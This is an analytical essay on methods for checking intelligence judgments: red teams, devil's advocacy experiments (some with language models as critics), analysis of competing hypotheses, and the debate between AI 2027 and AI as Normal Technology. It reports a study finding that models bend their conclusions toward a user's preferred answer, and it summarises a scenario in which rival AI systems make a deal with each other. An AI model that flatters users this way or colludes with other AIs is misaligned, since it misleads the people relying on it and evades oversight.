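A second opinion adds information if the reviewers find a new fact, correct an error or show that a rival explanation fits the evidence better than people had thought. Friedman and Zeckhauser report the Red Team's instructions and its low figure, but no such finding. They accept that the exercise may have stimulated discussion. But as far as the public record shows, it mainly widened the range of numbers given to a president who was already struggling to interpret them.

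The Red Team was told to doubt the case and still gave it a 40 per cent chance, so the case must have been fairly strong. But Obama could not tell how strong without knowing what the same people would have said if nobody had told them to be sceptical. The organisers could have asked them first for their honest estimate and then for the strongest argument that bin Laden was not there. That would have given Obama a real second opinion as well as a list of weaknesses to check. The reviewers could also have picked the most plausible other occupant, such as a drug dealer, and looked for a clue that would fit him but not bin Laden.

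US forces found bin Laden in the compound in May 2011 and killed him. The Red Team's estimate of 40 per cent had allowed for that outcome, so it is only modest evidence that the CIA team leader's estimate of 95 per cent was better. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally trustworthy should afterwards favour the higher one by about 70 to 30, because 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40) = 0.70. For estimates of 80 and 60 per cent, the same calculation gives only 57 to 43. By this measure, an analyst who had claimed to be certain would have looked best, even if the reasons were poor.

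If an analyst assigns an 80 per cent probability to events that happen 60 per cent of the time, it takes at least two dozen such forecasts to detect the error with any confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts seldom state probabilities in a form that anyone can score.

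## Experiments on devil's advocacy in groups

No one can know what Obama's advisers would have told him about the Abbottabad compound without the sceptical review. Experiments can measure the effect of a critic by giving many groups the same problem and randomly assigning a critic to some of them. The results are mildly encouraging about the quality of plans but much less clear about accuracy, which few of the experiments measured.

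### Criticism compared with consensus

The experiments of the 1980s mostly compared three ways of running a meeting. In devil's advocacy, part of the group proposes a plan and the rest attack it. In dialectical inquiry, the rest write an opposing plan from the same data but with contrary assumptions, and the two sides then debate. In the consensus method, the group talks until it reaches a decision everyone can accept.

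In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared two methods that use conflict, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, with consensus in groups of business students. A business case has no correct answer, so judges rated the quality of each group's recommendations and of the assumptions it had identified. Both conflict methods scored higher than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

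In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) suggested that conflict helps groups make better use of their members' abilities. Groups that used either form of conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members had produced alone, on average. This is a modest standard. If four members would score 4, 5, 6 and 9 on their own, a group that scores 7 beats their average of 6 but does worse than its best member.

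It is unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy took longer than dialectical inquiry but produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments up to then gave firmer support to devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk later found that devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation (*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*).

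Much of this research compared conflict with an "expert" approach, a weak baseline in which people receive one recommendation and nobody argues against it. Agencies have already argued over a National Intelligence Estimate line by line before any devil's advocate sees it, so another critic probably has less to add.

Many early studies also used a prediction task, in which people learn over repeated trials to forecast a number from several unreliable clues. This task is closer to intelligence work than a business case is, because the error in each forecast can be measured. But Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, called the findings from such tasks equivocal, and their own results suggested that the order in which people received the material might have affected the outcome. The evidence for organised conflict therefore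 comes mainly from judges' opinions of business plans.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth had doubted devil's advocacy for years before she began testing it in 1998. She published two experiments in 2001 and describes them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier trials that everyone would start low, and they all chose less than $150,000. The messages each participant read came from a script, not from the other people at the table. In some groups, all three supposed colleagues agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion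 or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same either way.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these, separated the participants' own thoughts from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and noted whether each person's thoughts favoured the original position or considered both sides. People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held.

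Nemeth's explanation is that listeners respond differently to a role-player than to a sincere opponent. They cannot tell whether a role-player means what they say, and they have no hope of persuading someone who is acting a part. A sincere and persistent opponent makes listeners consider that they might be wrong. On this account, arguing with a role-player lets them practice rebutting objections without that doubt, so they end up more convinced than they began.

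The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate could overcome this if the group knew she believed her case. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed comments from a script. She appeared either as an authentic dissenter or as one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with her own arguments, and one known to agree with them. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Only the authentic dissenter led them to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to agree with her own arguments did no better than the other two.

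That is discouraging for Israel's devil's advocate office, because it suggests that marking a paper as the writer's own view may not be enough if readers know the writer's job is to object. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, gives a common explanation for why devil's advocacy falls short, which is that an assigned critic has little to gain by pressing the argument and often gives up early. This may well happen in real meetings, but it cannot explain Nemeth's results, because her devil's advocates and sincere dissenters typed the same words.

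Neither experiment measured accuracy. The compensation question had no correct answer, and a longer list of solutions does not necessarily lead to a better final choice. Thoughts that defend a person's first view are harmful only if that view is wrong. The findings are consistent with those of the 1980s because an assigned critic can improve a plan that would otherwise go unchallenged and still stimulate less new thinking than a sincere critic would.

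An organisation that wants authentic dissent can invite someone who already disagrees. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 and abolished its traditional form in 1983. When it later considered making Mother Teresa a saint, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. The organisers of the 1976 exercise similarly recruited Team B members who believed what they argued. Neither team changed its view of Soviet objectives much, so sincere dissent does not guarantee open minds. An organisation also has to choose which disagreement to invite. The book extract suggests giving roles to experts with different knowledge, which at least does not require the organisation to guess in advance which way the prevailing view is wrong.

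### Language models in the role

If a language model plays devil's advocate, no member of the group has to risk becoming unpopular. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this idea on 350 people in 120 groups, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw a forecast from a separate AI system that the researchers had deliberately trained on a biased sample. GPT-3.5 argued against the majority's first opinion in some groups and against the AI forecast in others. It either posted three objections at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

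Two other teams used a "hidden profile" task, in which each member knows facts that the others do not, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) had 1,475 people in 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had a human or GPT-4o facilitator who encouraged them to share information, but none had a devil's advocate. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to pick the best of three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. GPT-5 had no information about which candidate was best.

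*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors appeared to control the junior's bonus, and the instructions led the junior to prefer a bolder option. In one version, a language model challenged the majority after every eight messages. In another, it also rewrote the junior's private objections and posted them as its own.

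| Study | Effect on the decision | Effect on members and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Accuracy rose by 0.135 standard deviations when the model argued with the AI forecast throughout; no significant effect when it opposed the majority | Groups whose model argued with the forecast throughout talked longest and rated their own performance lowest |
| Alsobay | No significant effect | Members shared more information |
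| Córdova and colleagues | Unanimous correct choices rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent | More messages of agreement; no change in reported workload |
| Lee and colleagues | Accuracy not measured, as no option was correct | Juniors' satisfaction rose by 1.17 points out of 7 with the model's own objections; their sense of safety fell by 1.40 when it relayed theirs |

The gain that Chiang and colleagues found, 0.135 standard deviations, is small and uncertain. On a question with a right and a wrong answer, it amounts to at most about seven percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero (0.002) to 0.269. The study compared four kinds of devil's advocate with the unassisted groups, and chance alone would produce at least one difference this convincing about one time in six. Groups also improved mainly on ordinary cases. On the defendants whom the biased system judged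 least accurately, where a sceptic was most needed, the devil's advocate did not reliably stop groups from following bad advice.

Opposing the majority is closest to what a devil's advocate does in an intelligence agency, and it had no detectable effect. Only 17 groups had the version that opposed the majority throughout the discussion, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The language model's debating was also limited. Its messages were repetitive and included questions about facts that nobody had, and one participant eventually suggested letting the devil "dance by its own". A newer model would probably argue better, but Nemeth's experiments suggest that better arguments alone may not solve the problem.

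Córdova and colleagues found a much larger effect, but their experiment does not show that devil's advocacy caused it. Every assisted group could receive summaries and prompts as well as objections, and nobody tested the three separately. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate. Assisted groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously for any candidate, right or wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement. Members may also have learned more. With a shared facilitator they revealed 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without help. But sharing a little more does not always improve decisions. Alsobay's larger experiment also increased sharing but not correct decisions.

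Lee and colleagues found that people discounted the model much as Nemeth's participants had discounted the role-player. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior told them. The juniors had expected their views to carry more weight if the model expressed them, and they felt less safe after watching the seniors dismiss those views. Only 12 juniors experienced each version, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Across all versions, the group chose what the seniors wanted about 80 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior said the model's objections had made disagreement less lonely, but another saw no point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same.

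### From the laboratory to an intelligence agency

Most participants in these studies were students or paid volunteers who met once, for an hour or two, over a problem they had never seen. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, recruited fast-rising middle managers and followed them over time, but still in a laboratory. Intelligence analysts, by contrast, know their critics, have reputations tied to their earlier judgments and will meet the same objector again. Familiarity could help if a critic earns trust, but it also gives colleagues time to learn to ignore the critic.

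The problems in these experiments differ from those in intelligence work more than the participants differ from analysts. In a hidden-profile task, the group's members already have every fact they need between them, and a critic can help by drawing those facts out. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes was partly like this, because the Energy Department's experts had knowledge that the CIA did not use. But no one in the US agencies knew that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons, so discussion could not have revealed it.

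Experimenters also choose problems that groups usually get wrong. In the hiring task of Córdova and colleagues, unassisted groups failed two times in three. Suppose that a challenge corrects 30 per cent of wrong judgments and overturns 5 per cent of right ones. If two-thirds of judgments start out wrong, the challenge raises accuracy by about 18 percentage points. If only a tenth start out wrong, it lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, because right judgments outnumber wrong ones nine to one. George Carver made the same objection in the 1970s, though without figures. Agencies should therefore reserve devil's advocacy for judgments that are unusually likely to be wrong, such as those that rest on a single source.

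There is little research on intelligence analysts themselves. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that reviewed a sample from a literature of more than 2,000 studies, rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. Its own experiment, with 21 graduate students in intelligence, confirmed two of the review's other findings but did not confirm this one. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, proposed controlled experiments under conditions like those in the agencies, and reviews of what the techniques had contributed to published intelligence.

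Such an experiment need not take years. An agency could pick questions that events will settle within months, assign a devil's advocate to half of them at random, and record the analysts' probabilities before and after the challenge. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 75 per cent correct, by the usual statistical standard, the agency would need about 1,250 questions with a devil's advocate and 1,250 without. Scoring the change in each probability should require fewer questions, because each would serve as its own comparison. Even a clear result on six-month questions might not hold for a ten-year estimate of another country's missiles, where a devil's advocate is more likely to challenge an assumption that nobody can yet check.

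## Analysis of competing hypotheses: the method and its tests

Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for particularly difficult intelligence problems. It needs no critic or rival team, and British and American agencies teach it widely. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the US handbook of structured techniques calls ACH "highly effective" for large amounts of data but offers no evidence. Researchers have tested the method several times, and most of the tests showed no gain in accuracy.

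### Heuer's eight steps

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer sets out eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence, including one's own assumptions and anything one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how well it fits each hypothesis.
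4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and drop evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Read down each column and try to refute the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items that the conclusion depends on, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or an adversary had planted them.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
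8. Name future events that would be a sign of error.

Working across the rows makes the analyst check whether evidence for a favourite hypothesis fits its rivals equally well. Heuer emphasised refutation because anyone can list many facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis, whereas one clear contradiction may rule it out.

Heuer also warned against rejecting a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it. In 1998 US agencies saw no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and India then tested one. Heuer argued that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was hiding preparations for a test, and would then have asked whether they could expect to see those preparations. This is good advice, although Heuer was applying it to a case whose outcome he knew.

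### A worked example

Suppose an analyst in 1976 wants to explain the Soviet missile build-up. The Soviet Union might have wanted a secure deterrent or enough superiority to win a nuclear war, or its arms industry might simply have kept producing missiles. In this table, a plus means the evidence fits the explanation and a minus means it does not.

| Evidence | Secure deterrence | War-winning superiority | Industrial momentum |
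|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger missile silos and command posts | + | + | + |
| Soviet military writing on how to win a nuclear war | − | + | + |
| Continued growth after passing the American total of launchers | − | + | + |
| Three new multiple-warhead missiles at almost the same time | − | − | + |
| A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | + | − | − |
| **Inconsistencies** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

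The ratings are debatable. For example, the treaty counts against superiority because a country planning to survive a nuclear war would want missile defences, and against industrial momentum because powerful arms makers would have fought to keep the contracts.

The analyst drops the evidence of stronger silos, because it fits all three explanations, and concludes that industrial momentum is the most likely explanation and secure deterrence the least likely. Heuer called such a count only a rough ranking, since some contradictions are more serious than others. But if the analyst counts each of the treaty's two minuses double, industrial momentum still comes first, with a total of 2 against 3 for each of the others. For the last step, the analyst could watch whether Moscow deployed warheads accurate enough to destroy American silos.

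Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, uses more of the information. For each cell, the analyst estimates how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true, a step Heuer suggested as an optional refinement. The ratio between the estimates for the same evidence under two explanations shows how diagnostic that evidence is. The figures below are illustrative.

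| Evidence | Secure deterrence | War-winning superiority | Industrial momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger silos | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Writing on winning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Growth past the American total | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three missiles at once | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Missile defence treaty | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **All five multiplied** | **0.065** | **0.026** | **0.054** |
| **Probability** | **45%** | **18%** | **37%** |

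The treaty favours deterrence over superiority by nine to one (0.9 / 0.1). To combine the evidence, the analyst multiplies the figures in each column. If the three explanations seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of each is its product divided by the sum of all three products. For deterrence, that is 0.065 / 0.145, or about 45 per cent.

Deterrence ranks first here, although it ranked last in the ACH count, for two reasons. First, the three objections to it are mild, while the treaty is a serious objection to both other explanations. Second, this analysis includes the evidence about silos, which the analyst had discarded. That evidence fits all three explanations, but it is one and a half times as likely under deterrence as under industrial momentum. Without it, industrial momentum would lead deterrence by 47 per cent to 38.

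The Bayesian answer is only as good as the estimates behind it. Raising the probability of the treaty under industrial momentum from 0.2 to 0.3 also puts that explanation ahead, again by 47 per cent to 38. An honest analyst would report that the two leading explanations were close and that much depended on how to interpret the treaty.

The starting probabilities also matter, and ACH has no step for them. If the analyst had good reason to begin with 60 per cent for superiority and 20 per cent for each of the others, superiority would finish narrowly ahead at 40 per cent.

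Both methods can also count the same fact twice. If the generals who wrote about winning a nuclear war also ordered the extra launchers, those two rows are partly the same evidence. And both assume that only one explanation is true, but Soviet records and interviews later pointed to a mixture of motives.

### The MITRE experiment

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran an early comparison of ACH with less formal approaches, and accounts of his results differ. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) described them as mixed, because ACH had helped analysts solve one problem but not another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he had found significant advantages for ACH.

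Cheikes and colleagues ran an experiment at MITRE, a US research organisation. They asked 24 employees of a large research company to judge three explanations for a fatal explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. The participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and stated their confidence in each explanation after every round. Half used ACH. The researchers measured confirmation bias by checking whether people rated new evidence more favourably when it supported an explanation they already believed. They could not measure accuracy because nobody has conclusively established the cause of the explosion.

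Among people with no experience as intelligence analysts, the correlation between earlier confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. A correlation of zero would mean that earlier beliefs made no difference. Among people with analytical experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. ACH therefore seemed to help people who were badly biased, while the experienced analysts had little bias to remove. But each group had only five to seven members, and the comparison was unplanned. ACH also did not significantly reduce people's attachment to the hypothesis they first favoured.

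### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy directly. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to solve a problem either using ACH, after training in it, or in their own way, with the training afterwards. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, assuming the characteristics were independent, the man had a 46 per cent chance of being a Conda, 31 per cent a Dengo, 15 per cent a Bango and 8 per cent an Acanda.

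Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, then examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment.

| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of how useful each clue was and its real value | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100 per cent | 177 per cent | 154 per cent |
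| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Analysts who used the tribes' population shares | 12 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Analysts whose conclusion matched their own earlier ratings | 64 per cent | 100 per cent of the 16 whom the researchers could check |
| Analysts who chose the most likely tribe | 36 per cent | 33 per cent |

ACH made the analysts much better at recognising useful evidence, but not at drawing a conclusion from it. Their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the other group, though a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Both groups did only a little better than guessing when they chose a tribe.

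The population shares help to explain this. The man's characteristics fitted the Acanda and the Conda about equally well, and the Conda were the better answer mainly because there were six times as many of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel acknowledge that this made the task hard for a method that does not use starting probabilities. But intelligence problems often have this structure. Most military exercises, for example, do not end in an invasion.

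The trained analysts also did not fully follow Heuer's method. Only five of the 25 judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Only one applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence. The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH training than of ACH carried out perfectly.

### Later experiments

Whitesmith (2022), in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff, using a scenario that drew on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce either confirmation bias or the effect of the order of the evidence on the conclusion. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on how credible people found the information. Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had a 78 per cent chance of detecting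 a large effect but only a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium one, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence more like that in intelligence reports. Participants used background checks and informants of varying reliability to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. There was no correct answer, so the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with the reliability they had assigned to each kind of source. ACH did not make judgments more consistent, and people who used it were slightly less consistent across two cases with the same structure, although this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

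ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If they had said that a certain kind of informant was right half the time, that informant's claim should not have favoured either explanation, but on average it had about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable claim. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users treated two clues that always occurred together as independent.

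Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, studied the layout of Heuer's table. In their first study, 161 university students and staff compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. Some saw the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, some saw them in rows, and others read paragraphs. The researchers chose the evidence so that people who counted only support would pick one hypothesis, and people who took account of contradictions would pick the other. Most people who saw Heuer's layout or the paragraphs counted only support, but most who saw the hypotheses in rows did not. Swapping the table's rows and columns may therefore be an easy way to improve ACH, if other researchers can repeat the result.

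Their second study gave reason to doubt that analysts need ACH. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66 per cent weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence and 15 per cent relied on contradicting evidence, as ACH recommends. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, 98 per cent of those who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, compared with a third of those who relied on contradicting evidence, though that group had only nine people. The participants also had no earlier judgment to defend, whereas Heuer worried about analysts who had already chosen a favourite hypothesis.

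### Recalibration and averaging

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the British analysts' probabilities afterwards. If an analyst gave the four tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120, one correction would be to subtract five points from each, giving 15, 25, 35 and 25 per cent. Adjustments of this kind reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15, and the gap between the ACH group and the others almost disappeared. Dividing each probability by the total instead reduced the error to 13 points.

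This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe a 25 per cent probability would have had an average error of 13.5 points. Recalibration corrected the analysts' arithmetic but did not show that they had learned much from the evidence.

Averaging the recalibrated probabilities reduced the error further, to 9 points when all 50 sets were included. Groups of three were enough for most of the reduction. Averages of larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately. Averaging random answers reduced their error too, since it pulled them towards 25 per cent for each tribe, but it did not improve the ranking of the tribes. The analysts' judgments therefore contained some knowledge that individual mistakes had obscured.

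An agency could easily adopt both corrections, because they only require a few analysts to write down their probabilities separately. Neither would help if all the analysts relied on the same false report. In the earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, averaged judgments were more accurate before people used ACH than afterward, and the difference grew with the size of the group.

### What defenders and critics say

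Heuer conceded that no method guarantees a correct answer, but he thought ACH improved the odds. He also valued the table as an audit trail that lets colleagues see which piece of evidence they disagree about. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, a table could have shown reviewers how much of the nuclear judgment depended on the tubes.

The audit trail is less useful if the analyst's conclusion doesn't come from the table, as happened with about a third of the ACH group in the British experiment. A careful reviewer could spot the mismatch. But Heuer also told analysts who disagreed with their table to add whatever they had left out. This is reasonable advice, but it also lets a stubborn analyst adjust the table until it supports the hypothesis they already favoured.

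Defenders can also blame poor training. The British analysts had only a half-day session, and most did not follow the scoring rule. More practice might help, but their departure from the rule was sensible, because evidence in favour of a hypothesis should count too. Agencies also change the method. According to Dhami, Belton and Mandel, a British defence handbook tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and then add the scores. Adding is a poor substitute for multiplying. In the Soviet example, the probabilities in each column add to 3.1, so the three explanations would tie.

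Another reply is that invented tribes are nothing like real intelligence problems. The critics answer that a method that fails on tidy problems is unlikely to work on messy ones, and Karvetski and Mandel found no benefit with less tidy evidence either. The question is still partly open, because the main experiments supplied the hypotheses and so did not test whether ACH helps analysts think of a hypothesis they would have missed, which is what Heuer wanted in the Indian case. Most also used so few items of evidence that people could manage without a table.

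The theoretical objections are harder to answer. Heuer borrowed the emphasis on refutation from the philosophy of science, where a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence analysts usually try to explain particular events, and a single fact rarely rules out such an explanation. The scoring rule also ranks a hypothesis with four strong pieces of supporting evidence and one strong objection below a hypothesis with almost no support and one weak objection.

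The scores can also depend on how readily an analyst uses the word "strongly". Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against one hypothesis and that three items count somewhat more against another. The first hypothesis scores 5. The second scores 6 if an analyst calls all three items against it strong, 5 if two, and 3 if none. The three analysts reach three different rankings, although they hardly disagree about the evidence. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) adds that ACH doesn't help analysts judge how rival explanations interact or when the evidence is strong enough to choose one.

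John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed six experiments in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it may be useful. They advised agencies not to require it. Their review was not independent, because Mandel had helped run several of the experiments, but Whitesmith and the MITRE team also found no reliable benefit. Other writers still recommend the method. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes that people investigating cyberattacks repeat it, using each table to identify evidence that could disprove a hypothesis. This is a better use of the table than counting minuses, because investigators learn what to look for next.

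### Language models and ACH

Language models could do some of the steps that people find difficult. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and accident investigation. They removed the conclusions from each case and asked the models to propose hypotheses worth investigating, which resembles Heuer's first step. Another language model compared the answers in pairs and ranked three of the models above hypotheses taken from the experts' finished reports. The effects of giving the models structured analytic techniques varied from model to model. The judging model assessed the quality of the hypotheses, not whether they were true.

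Language models can also fill in the table's cells. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) describes an experiment in which two early versions of ChatGPT rated the consistency of pairs of statements from 0 to 10. The ratings were reasonable, though the reasoning was sometimes flawed. The paper also cites evidence that some models can rate a whole set of statements at once more accurately than people can. If so, a model could apply one scale to an entire table, which almost none of the British analysts managed. It would still need a better way to combine the ratings than counting the negative ones.

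A model may also favour the answer its user seems to want. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that the most accurate models under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. An analyst who reveals a favourite hypothesis could therefore get a table that supports it. A simple precaution would be to have the model rate the evidence before the analyst shares a view.

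Developers are already building such tools. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a system that lets an analyst write two competing five-year judgments and compare both with a collection of documents. Its developers evaluated it with example scenarios and comments from experts. None of these projects measured whether ACH made a model's conclusions more accurate. This would be much easier to test with models than with people, because a model can answer thousands of questions with and without ACH. Researchers would have to choose questions whose answers emerged after the model's training, or the model might remember the answers.

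## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two rival accounts of the AI future

The best-known rival hypotheses about the future of AI come from two works published twelve days apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will take over AI research and improve itself until it far exceeds human ability, more likely than not within ten years. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. The two teams of writers have since published a joint article and each has shifted its position, but little of the evidence so far clearly favours either hypothesis.

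### A feedback loop inside the laboratory

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. He and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, then threw it away and rewrote it from scratch in the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

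In the story, AI agents in mid-2025 can order a burrito but often make mistakes, while specialised agents begin to change programming. OpenBrain then builds data centres for a model that takes 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. AI automates much of the coding in early 2026. During 2027 it advances from automating all coding to superintelligence, ability far beyond that of the best humans. The story has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". In the race ending, the United States and China set their AI systems against each other, and the systems make a deal with each other.

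The step from coding to superintelligence depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. AI 2027 predicts that this will happen first inside the AI companies, which are lightly regulated and good at using their own products.

### A long chain outside it

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, has no story and few dates. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan uses software as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple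 apps, and in the last stage software becomes extremely personalised.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or insurance claims. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because nobody could be sure newer methods were safe. Learning from real-world experience can also be slow. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them practise everywhere at once.

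A hypothetical example shows how much these limits matter. Suppose a new generation of AI takes two years to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If AI can speed up all the work, the next three generations take 12, six and three months. But if one of the original two years is needed to gather experience from real users, which AI cannot speed up, they take 18, 15 and 13.5 months. Progress explodes in the first case but stays steady in the second, because every generation still takes more than a year.

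Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI eventually to automate most cognitive tasks, and they do not claim that it will stop improving. They present their account as "the median outcome" but have not tried to attach probabilities to it. Without a range around that median, readers have little idea how surprised the two would be if change came much faster.

### The reply and the answer to it

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's claims. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy an AI tool that predicts sepsis, but a survey had found 76 per cent of doctors using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. On limits to the speed of AI progress, it argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so there must be faster ways to learn than those used for self-driving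 cars.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cited a different survey of doctors, which also found that most of them used AI, though the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, and a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a year could count as a user in either. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the number of users shows little about how far a profession has changed. But *AI 2027* depends less on doctors than on AI companies, where the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest.

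The AI Futures Project called AI self-improvement the key point of disagreement between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor did not consider it a crux, because they thought the main obstacles lay outside AI systems and better technical design could not remove them. However, they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

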